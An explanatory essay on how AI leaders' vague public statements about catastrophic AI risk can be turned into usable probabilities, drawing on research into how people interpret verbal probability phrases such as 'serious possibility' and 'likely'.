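# Turning AI leaders' vague statements about risk into usable probabilities

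## What AI leaders say about risk and what a usable probability contains

Many people who build advanced AI systems have said publicly that these systems could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Some give a percentage. Others use phrases such as "pretty high" or "not zero", or give only a minimum. Journalists, forecasters and compilers of public lists then turn these remarks into probabilities, usually called p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The published number may differ from the original remark in what it refers to as well as in size, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell.

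### Four kinds of public statement

The loosest kind is a verbal probability, a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) quotes Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, the same words follow "but that doesn't mean", a clause that seems to break off, so a literal reader could take them as a denial that the risk is high. But Pichai then expressed faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment", which makes more sense if he does think the risk is high.

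A bound gives only a minimum or a maximum. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, estimates a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, according to *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). Other ranges are so wide that they contain almost no information. In an interview that Fortune covered, Hinton said the probability of an AI takeover is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that.

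Some leaders decline to give a number. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Lex Fridman in 2025 that he had no p(doom) figure because one would imply a level of precision that does not exist, but he immediately went on to call the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Royle in August 2026 that the chance is not zero and that anything beyond that would be a guess. When Hinton was asked for a number, he laughed, offered somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and settled on "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). All three refusals came with a phrase or a bound, which is enough for a list-maker to write down ">0%".

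### What a probability of a one-off event means

A probability for an event that can happen only once, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, is a degree of belief. It measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly a particular person expects the event. A weather forecaster can base a 20% chance of rain on many similar past days, but there are no past arrivals of superhuman AI to draw on.

Betting odds give this idea a definite meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. A person who would be equally happy to buy or sell that ticket at $20 has a degree of belief of 20% that the candidate will win, because 0.20 × $100 = $20. A bookmaker would express this as odds of 4 to 1 against. Odds of a to b against correspond to a probability of b/(a + b), here 1/5. Someone who pays $20 for this ticket and $90 for another that pays $100 if the candidate loses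 spends $110 to collect $100, whoever wins. A person can avoid this sort of guaranteed loss only if their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work because nobody would be left to collect. Instead, a doubter can pay a worried person $100 today, and the worried person repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity still exists. If p is the probability of extinction by that date, the fair repayment, ignoring interest, is $100/(1 − p), or about $111 at 10% and $133 at 25%. Few people will want to make this bet, but imagining it is a decent test of what a speaker means. Someone who says "10%" but would be unwilling to repay $105 is probably using the number for emphasis.

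A sincere degree of belief can still be a poor guide. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events given a 20% probability should occur. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so a single outcome cannot show that a forecast of 20% was wrong. Good calibration also does not guarantee a useful forecast. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who announces 20% every morning can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

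Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe against a long run of similar events. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions. He tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Harford observes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the event is the death of everyone. Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. People can score the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. A good record there would be some evidence that the forecasts of larger losses are reliable, though how much depends on whether small and large disasters have similar causes. Skill at predicting costly software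 failures might not carry over to predicting whether humans lose control of AI altogether.

### The five parts of a usable probability

To compare one leader's probability with another's, or to act on it, a listener needs five things from the speaker: a definition of the event, a time horizon, a condition, a number or range, and a statement of whether the figure is an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate.

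The event definition is the exact outcome that the probability refers to. "Doom" is not exact enough, because people use it for different outcomes. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A person can consistently give 5% to extinction and 30% to loss of control, so someone who answers "30%" may agree about both outcomes with a colleague who answers "5%" and means only extinction.

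The horizon is the date or period by which the outcome must happen. Its effect can be large. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, so the ceiling rises tenfold with the later date. Horizons also change how two similar-looking figures compare. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 10% to 20% over three decades would work out at about 3.5% to 7% per decade, well below a claim of "over 10%" for the next decade alone. (Constant risk is a simplification, and someone who expects the critical period to come soon would put more of the danger into the first decade.)

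A condition is something assumed to be true when a probability is given. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without more robust methods of keeping it to human intentions. He added that most people could die if humanity loses control. Axios printed both remarks, and both are conditional. To get an unconditional probability, a reader has to multiply the conditional probability by the probability of the condition, then add the chance of the outcome occurring without it. For example, if catastrophe has a 40% chance given superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the period in question, the chance of both is 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, to which the reader must add the chance of an AI catastrophe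 without superintelligence.

AI leaders often don't state the conditions their risk estimates depend on. Pichai called the "underlying risk" "pretty high", but he argued in the same passage that if p(doom) really is high, all of humanity will at some point work to bring it down. The "underlying risk" therefore seems to be the risk before that response. He was optimistic about the risk after it, which would be a separate, lower number.

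The number or range is the part people usually ask for. A single bound is incomplete, since "over 10%" fits both a speaker who believes 11% and one who believes 90%. "Non-zero" rules out almost nothing. A range with a lower and an upper bound is better, but it helps to know why it is wide. The speaker may be unsure what to believe, or may have one figure for extinction and a higher one for lesser disasters. Hassabis's worry about false precision is a fair objection to "17%" but a weaker one to "somewhere between 2% and 40%", which conveys the uncertainty and still gives a listener figures to use.

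The last part is whether the estimate takes other people's opinions into account. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered estimate is that person's probability after giving weight to what others believe. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10% to 20% as his all-things-considered estimate. The two kinds of estimate suit different purposes. A person deciding how to act should normally use the all-things-considered estimate. Someone averaging many experts' views should prefer independent impressions, because experts who have already moved toward one another's views will seem to agree more than their separate reasoning supports.

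A number alone does not make a statement usable, as a well-known remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shows. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Here is that sentence set against the five parts:

| Part | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|
| Event definition | Missing. "Really, really badly" could mean extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a long economic collapse |
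| Horizon | Missing. The outcome could be due in five years or at any time in the future |
| Condition | Missing. The figure might assume current policies, or might allow for governments and companies changing course |
| Number or range | 25% |
| Independent impression or all-things-considered estimate | Missing |

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Amodei paired the 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes badly with a 3 in 4 chance that it goes well. The two add up to 1, which leaves no room for a mediocre outcome. Either "badly" covers a good deal more than extinction, or Amodei was using round figures and did not intend anyone to do arithmetic with them. Royle's article, however, narrows the event by explaining "the future" in a parenthesis as "our existence".

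A complete version of Amodei's statement might read, "Based on my own reasoning, and assuming no new international agreement, I think there is a 25% chance that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050." Amodei has not said this. The added details are invented, and changing any of them could change the probability.

### How p(doom) reached the public, and who uses the numbers

The term "p(doom)" is older than the current AI companies. The programmer Tim Tyler apparently used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who study reasoning and AI risk. Tyler, a skeptic, was writing about predictions of the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and one reason he suggested was attention-seeking. The expression then circulated as shorthand on the forum and among AI researchers. It came into wide use in 2023,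 after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists, including Hinton, began to warn about the technology.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him. Axios described the result as an online panic, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

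Axios also noted that the two audiences hear the same figure differently. Inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear a safety alarm because almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The public's reading is reasonable if the 10% is a real degree of belief, which justifies the same precautions whether it comes from accident statistics or from ignorance, though a belief based on ignorance should change more readily when new evidence arrives. The public misreads the figure if the speaker meant only "I can't rule this out" and picked a round number. Hinton's own description is closer to the second case. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling".

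People use the figures for different purposes. News readers want to know how worried to be. Harford suspects that people exchange p(doom) figures largely as small talk or to get attention, and doubts that doing so is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulation. Forecasters want to compare the figures with their own estimates, so the missing parts matter most to them. Nobody can say whether Amodei's 25% conflicts with a forecast of under 5% for a billion deaths by 2050 until Amodei names an event and a date. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI. A legislator considering such a ban has to weigh its drawbacks against the size of the risk, and calling the risk "non-zero" gives little idea of its size.

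Leaders' statements about risk are also now part of a lawsuit. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being.

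The plaintiffs cite remarks by four chief executives, and only Amodei gave a number, the 25%. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk of SpaceX warned that AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" but gave no odds. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta listed safety concerns. The plaintiffs add that the threat Amodei described includes a large-scale biological attack, but the news report they cite for this dates from July 2023, two years before he gave the figure. They may not need a precise probability, since much of their case is that the companies know of the danger and have no reliable way to control it. Amodei's remark is poor support for their stronger allegation, about the odds of everyone dying, because he did not say that was the event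 he had in mind.

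## How people translate probability words into numbers

### "Serious possibility" and "fair chance"

Intelligence officers had trouble with vague odds decades before AI executives did. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reported that an invasion of Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he had in mind about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower.

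Kent then put the same question to the members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, so people who thought an attack improbable had signed the same sentence as people who thought it very probable. This troubled Kent perhaps more than the chairman's misreading had. The office had already issued 28 other estimates, and he now wondered whether the board had really agreed on any of them.

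The other famous case is the Bay of Pigs. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their paper (in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*) gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to the history website *JFK's War with the National Security Establishment*, the chiefs had put the chance at only 30%. That figure is less reliable than Kent's because it comes from a secondary account, while Kent was describing his own conversation.

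It is unclear what number President Kennedy took from "fair chance." Ordinary readers put the phrase at about 51%, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which pooled published ratings of 115 phrases to test language models against them. If Kennedy read it the same way, he thought the plan had about an even chance, while its reviewers thought failure was more than twice as likely as success. The landing on April 17 was a disaster. The phrase may not have determined Kennedy's decision to go ahead, since eleven of the twelve advisers he polled on April 4 voted for it. The chiefs also wrote that success depended on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, so a reader who was told "30%" but missed that condition would still have misjudged the plan.

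Kent's evidence came from a handful of colleagues. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Respondents gave each expression on a list a value from 0 to 100, in steps of 10. Wark counted a phrase as having a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" met that standard, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75. "Serious possibility" did not, because only about half of each group came within 10 points of the group's most common answer, which was 60 among analysts and 70 among policy officers.

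The analysts' answers for "serious possibility" also clustered around two separate values, which suggests that the phrase had two fairly distinct meanings within the same profession. Policy officers gave lower numbers than analysts for most expressions but a higher one for this phrase, the reverse of what happened in 1951. So the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia probably did not come from a general habit among policy officers of reading "serious possibility" as a low number.

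### Measurements from 1967 to 2026

Most later studies have used a similar design, in which people see a list of phrases and write a number beside each. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, had 188 people do this for 41 phrases. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79 and "quite unlikely" 0.11. If the two phrases were symmetrical, "quite unlikely" would have averaged 0.21, so a reader cannot find the value of a negative phrase by subtracting the positive phrase's value from 1.

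Beyth-Marom (1982) reported that the middle half of people's numbers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%, a range that Duan and colleagues reproduce. About a quarter of the answers were therefore at or below 55%, and another quarter were at or above 85%.

In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz tested whether people disagree about probability words because they are asked to pick a single number for a word that covers several. They asked people for the number that best represented each of 18 expressions, the range of numbers each could cover, and which expressions suited 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The three methods gave closely matching results, and "probable" and "likely" meant the same thing numerically. But individual estimates for "likely" still ran from 50% to 95%.

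Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants read sentences from American intelligence reports and gave minimum, best and maximum estimates of the probability the writers meant. Some also had access to official numerical definitions. Most participants later judged the phrases on their own. The average best estimate for "likely" was 73% in a sentence and 75% alone, while for "unlikely" it was 29% in a sentence and 22% alone. People also disagreed more about the negative word. When they read the words in sentences, the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 13 points for "likely" and almost 21 for "unlikely".

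The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz that Adam Kucharski describes in *CAPphrase* (2026). More than 5,000 people gave a number from 0 to 100 for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order. The table shows nine of the phrases, with figures that Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated from 5,174 people's answers.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation (points) |
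|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 6.0 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | 18.2 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Very good chance | 80% | 70–90% | 9.9 |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 10.9 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

People agree closely on the numbers for "about even" and for phrases close to certainty. They agree least on phrases that mainly mean something is possible, such as "could happen" and "realistic possibility". AI leaders tend to use such phrases.

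The quiz's participants chose to take part, most live in Britain or the United States, and Thimons notes that they are highly educated, so the general public might answer differently. Participants also favored round numbers. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in 5, so a five-point gap between two phrases may not mean much.

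Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people. They calculated pooled averages for the 35 expressions that at least four studies covered. These rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain, so the pooled averages are a rough guide, and a new group of people could easily produce an average several points away.

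### Membership functions

A single number doesn't show how vaguely a person uses a phrase. Someone who gives 75% for "likely" would usually also accept 70% or 80%, and perhaps 65% as a poorer fit. The psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues (1986) represented this vagueness with a membership function, a curve showing how well each probability from 0% to 100% fits a phrase for a given person. The curve's height ranges from 0, where the phrase does not fit at all, to 1, where it fits perfectly.

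To draw the curve, a researcher names a phrase, goes through a series of probabilities and asks the person how well the phrase describes each one. The researcher then plots the ratings and joins them up. This takes many questions per phrase. Wintle and colleagues, adapting an approach from Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), used a shortcut with only three, asking for the lowest probability the phrase could mean (L), the best estimate (B) and the highest (H). The curve is then a triangle that rises in a straight line from 0 at L to 1 at B and falls back to 0 at H. For a probability p, the fit is

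- (p − L)/(B − L) if p lies between L and B,
- (H − p)/(H − B) if p lies between B and H,
- 0 anywhere else.

The peak marks the probability that the phrase best describes for that person. The width, H − L, shows how vague the phrase is for them, because a wider triangle means they would use the phrase for more values.

Two invented readers, Anna and Ben, both hear that there is "a real chance" of an AI catastrophe. Anna thinks the phrase could mean anything from 10% to 50%, and her best estimate is 25%. Ben's range is 40% to 80%, and his best estimate is 60%. At 45%, Anna's fit is (50 − 45)/(50 − 25) = 0.20 and Ben's is (45 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.25. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

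| Probability | Fit for Anna | Fit for Ben | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both triangles are 40 points wide, so the phrase is equally vague for Anna and Ben. Their peaks, however, are 35 points apart. If Anna thought harder about what she means, her triangle would become narrower but no closer to Ben's.

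Averaging does not help much either. The mean of their best estimates, 42.5%, is a poor translation of the phrase for both of them, with a fit of 0.30 for Anna and about 0.13 for Ben. The averaged curve has two peaks with a dip between them, rather like the analysts' answers for "serious possibility", and a list that gave only the mean would hide this.

The height of the curve measures how well the phrase fits each probability. Anna's 0.67 at 20% means that "a real chance" describes a 20% risk fairly well in her usage, not that a speaker who used the phrase had a 67% chance of believing the risk was 20%. To estimate what the speaker believed, a listener would also have to judge how plausible each belief was before the speaker said anything. The triangle is also a simplification. If "a real chance" fits everything from 20% to 40% equally well for someone, their curve has a flat top, which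 the longer method would reveal but the three questions cannot.

### Stable averages and scattered individuals

Probability words have roughly established numerical meanings when averaged across a group, but individuals disagree widely about what they mean, at least for the vaguer phrases. People often cite this research as showing only that the meanings are well established, or only that nobody agrees on them.

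The average probability people assign to "likely", for example, is stable across studies. Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put it at 72% in the 1960s, and the most common answer among Wark's analysts was 70%. Wintle and colleagues found 73% to 75% half a century later, and the mean in Kucharski's quiz is 72.6%. "Very likely" averages 84% in the medical studies pooled in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* and 85% in the table that Duan and colleagues compiled from other sources.

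The order of phrases is even more stable. In a comparison described by Vogel and colleagues, British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but attached considerably different numbers to them. Even averages can shift a lot with context. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of sentences about climate change in which "likely" averaged only 54% and "unlikely" 44%.

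An average can be precise even when people disagree widely. Its standard error, which measures its uncertainty, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For "realistic possibility" in Kucharski's data, that is 20.5/√5,174, or about 0.3 percentage points, so the average answer for people like these is almost certainly within a point of 57%. Yet the middle 80% of individual answers run from 25% to 80%. Surveying another 5,000 people would make the average more precise but leave that range about the same.

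To interpret one speaker's remark, a list-maker needs the range of quiz participants' answers. Suppose a chief executive says that an AI catastrophe "could happen", and the list-maker looks up the phrase and enters 40%. At least one participant in ten thought the phrase meant 15% or less, and at least one in ten thought it meant 60% or more. The executive might have meant a number as low or as high as theirs. Based on the phrase alone, the entry should be something like "15% to 60%", and even that assumes that executives use words as quiz participants do.

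The assumption is shaky because most of these studies asked people how they interpret a phrase, whereas a leader making a remark is choosing one. The averages are good evidence of how the public will hear "likely", but weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. A newspaper editor deciding whether a quotation will mislead readers can reasonably use the average, but a forecaster who wants the speaker's own probability needs information about the speaker.

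*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several literature reviews have concluded that each person interprets probability words consistently, even though people differ from one another. Other studies dispute how consistent individuals are. Dhami and Wallsten found that people have very different vocabularies for probability, but that phrases holding the same rank in two people's vocabularies have similar meanings. For example, if one person's third-strongest phrase is "a good chance" and another's is "quite possible", the two phrases could mean much the same probability.

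So the best guide to what Sundar Pichai meant by "pretty high" would be other things he has called "pretty high", especially any he also gave a number for, and the stronger and weaker phrases he could have chosen instead. Gathering this evidence is much more work than looking up a word, and for many leaders the record is probably too thin. List-makers may also not realize they need it. Vogel and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people are unaware of how much others' interpretations vary.

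### The phrases AI leaders use

"Non-zero", "pretty high" and "a real chance" are not among Kucharski's 19 phrases, Vogel and colleagues' 35, Wark's list or Duan and colleagues' 115. Anyone who gives them a number from these studies is using one measured for a different phrase.

The phrase closest to "a real chance" is "real possibility". Collins reports in *Words of estimative probability* that, in a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, 90% of the answers for "real possibility" lay between 20% and 80%, the same range Kent found on his board in 1951. In Duan and colleagues' table, the averages for other similar phrases are 51% for "fair chance", 62% for "reasonable chance" and 72% for "meaningful chance". Choosing a different near-synonym can therefore move the estimate by 20 points, even before accounting for disagreement among readers.

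That table is only a rough guide. Duan and colleagues had to combine averages, ranges and seven-point scales, and some of the results do not match Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis. They list "impossible" at 0% and "reasonably possible" at 50%, while the meta-analysis gives 7% and 62%. Several of the phrases closest to AI leaders' language, including "reasonable chance" and "meaningful chance", have only 27 ratings each.

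The same table's figures for "pretty good chance" (67%) and "high chance" (81%) are not good translations of Pichai's remark that "the risk is pretty high," because he was describing a risk. People call a risk high when it is higher than they are willing to accept, and for human extinction that point could be 5% or lower. His remark is therefore compatible with probabilities that nobody would describe as a high chance, and we can't determine from the word-to-number studies which probability he had in mind.

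Duan and colleagues put "can't rule out entirely" at about 37%, again from 27 ratings. A list-maker should be reluctant to use that figure, because a scientist who can't rule something out may think its probability is 1%, and the literal meaning of the phrase sets no upper limit either.

The same table gives "non-negligible chance" an average of 60%. Applying that figure to Demis Hassabis's statement that the risk is "probably non-negligible" would make one of the most guarded statements by an AI leader look like one of the most alarming. Taken literally, a non-negligible risk is any risk too large to ignore, which for a catastrophe might be a fraction of 1%. Hassabis also said "probably", so he was unsure even whether the risk was too large to ignore. Few people who have heard him decline to give a number would conclude that he thinks disaster is more likely than not.

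Taken literally, "non-zero" includes even "almost no chance", which has a median of 2%. Kent approved of how statisticians and scientists sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability". But he also recognized that in ordinary speech "possible" often means something fairly improbable, below 40%, 30% or 20% depending on the speaker. Wark's respondents most often put "possibly" at 50%, but there was little agreement among them. If people interpret "non-zero" in a similar way, some will take it to mean only that the risk isn't zero, and others that the risk is substantial.

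Kent wanted analysts to write "possible", with no adjective, when an event was important but they could not estimate its odds. That usage suits some AI leaders' statements better than converting them into numbers does. Geoffrey Hinton's "not inconceivable" may be an example, since Kent listed "conceivable" as a synonym for "possible". Another may be Lila Ibrahim's remark that the chance of catastrophe is not zero and that anything more would be a guess. If she meant that she could not estimate the odds, there is no percentage to infer from her remark, and the accurate entry in a list of estimates is "gave no estimate".

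## Why the same word can mean different numbers

Most averages from quizzes and surveys describe how people read a phrase on its own or in a fairly neutral sentence. Someone who hears "it's possible" in an interview also knows what event the speaker means, how bad it would be, and what the speaker might prefer not to say outright. All of this can change the number the listener infers, and for human extinction some of the changes go in opposite directions.

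### Rare events

People tend to read the same word as a lower number when the event it describes has a low base rate, meaning that it rarely happens in general. The word covers a range of numbers, and listeners use what they already know about the event to help them choose one within that range.

In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (1986), Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox tested how an event's base rate affects the number people attach to a word. Professional weather forecasters judged statements about medical situations, and students judged forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate, meaning how probable a separate group had rated it beforehand. Readings of "possible" and of stronger terms rose steeply with the base rate, while readings of weak terms such as "rarely" changed much less. The students seemed to average the word's meaning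 and the base rate in some way.

Suppose a listener takes "likely" on its own to mean 75%, then averages that with the event's base rate, giving the word a weight of 70% and the base rate 30% (weights invented for this example). If such events happen 60% of the time, the listener arrives at 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 60 = 70.5%. If they happen 5% of the time, the listener arrives at 54% from the same word.

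Context can affect how people describe and remember even an exact probability. In an experiment that Patt and Schrag describe in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people learned the numerical probability of catching malaria on a trip. Those who thought the trip was to Honolulu described that probability with words such as "quite unlikely", while those who thought it was to Calcutta chose stronger words and later remembered the number as higher.

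The meaning of "high" also depends on what is normal in a field. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) cites a 1996 scale for medical risks that labels anything above 1% a high risk. Students and even doctors thought the same label meant 40% to 50%. Sundar Pichai's "pretty high" could fit either standard, depending on whether he was comparing AI's risk with that of other technologies or with even odds.

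AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, so listeners have to supply their own base rate. Someone who thinks of failed doomsday predictions will start near zero, while someone who thinks of what humans have done to less capable species may start much higher. If both average as the students did, the first will take "a real possibility" to mean a fairly small probability and the second a fairly large one, and each will think the leader partly agrees with them. Interpretations of "unlikely" should differ less, because base rates have less effect on weak terms. But many AI leaders use phrases closer to "possible", which the experiments found to be sensitive to base rates.

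### Grave events

Listeners also tend to read a phrase as a higher number when the outcome is worse. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. Severity and base rate both influenced the answers, but context also had strong effects that neither factor explained, so a formula using only those two would be incomplete.

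Severity is hard to study because serious conditions are often rare. Blindness, for example, is much worse than a headache but also much less common, so its low base rate could hide an effect of its severity.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, avoided the problem by choosing two conditions that were about equally common in France, deafness and insomnia. They asked 810 adults to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from each one soon. The best-fitting probabilities (the peaks of participants' membership functions) averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia. This 8-point gap is small compared with the disagreement among participants, whose answers had a standard deviation of more than 30 points for both conditions. The researchers had also left out 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news, which made the effect clearer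 than it would have been in the full sample.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, cites Harris and Corner (2011) and the two studies above as evidence that the severity effect persists when base rates are controlled. Harris and Corner argue that people who underestimate the chance of a disaster may fail to prepare for it, which usually does more harm than preparing for a disaster that never comes. Listeners who are unsure what a vague phrase means therefore lean toward the top of its range.

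Suppose "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 30%, with every value equally plausible. If overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, the best single reading is the midpoint, 17.5%. If each point of underestimation is four times as bad as each point of overestimation, the best reading is 25%, the value with four-fifths of the range below it.

This is sensible for someone choosing precautions on the spot, but someone compiling a list of what speakers believe should use the midpoint. Otherwise the list's numbers will already reflect how terrible extinction would be, and a policymaker who then allows for that severity will count it twice.

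Human extinction is unprecedented, which lowers the number a listener reads into a word like "possible", but it is also about as severe as an outcome can be, which raises the number. Suppose a listener would read "possible" as 40% in a neutral sentence and puts the base rate for extinction at 1%. If the base rate gets 30% of the weight, the reading falls to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 1 = 28.3%. Adding 8 points for severity, the effect found for deafness, brings it to 36.3%, still below 40%. If the base rate gets only 10% of the weight, the same calculation gives 44.1%, above 40%.

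These studies don't measure the weight or the size of the severity effect for extinction. The effect might be much larger than it is for deafness, or it might stop growing once an outcome is bad enough. Without those measurements, a list-maker has no good reason to raise or lower a phrase's average because the subject is extinction. It makes more sense to keep the average and widen the range around it.

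### Softened bad news

Bonnefon and Villejoubert explained the severity effect differently. A doctor who tells a patient "you will possibly go deaf" may be unsure, or may be fairly sure and trying to break the news gently. When asked which it was, 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. The table shows the average best-fitting probability for each group.

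| Why the listener thought the doctor said "possibly" | Deafness | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was not sure | 55% | 57% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 74% | 71% |
| All listeners | 67% | 59% |

In each of the first two rows, the numbers for the two conditions are similar. The averages for all listeners differ because far more people suspected the doctor of being tactful about deafness than about insomnia. Severity had almost no effect on the answers of the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases. They averaged 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

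One weakness is that participants chose a number before they chose a reason. Someone who had already given a high number might have picked "tactful" to justify it. However, *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2015) notes that in related experiments the effect appeared whichever question came first.

The explanations based on tact and on the harm from mistakes make different predictions about AI. If listeners raise their estimates only because they suspect tact, someone who thinks Demis Hassabis is speaking plainly should not read a higher number into his words, however terrible the outcome. If the harm from mistakes also matters, the same listener will still lean toward a higher number.

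Listeners are right that people soften bad news. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2013) asked 84 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% risk, either that the friend's car would break down or that an investment would lose money. They chose weaker phrases when told to be tactful or to avoid blame than when told to be informative. In another experiment, participants described real prospects in their own city to a new neighbor. Tactful speakers gave lower probabilities than plain speakers for a burglary but higher ones for finding a good cheap car. So politeness seems to move a statement toward what the listener wants to hear.

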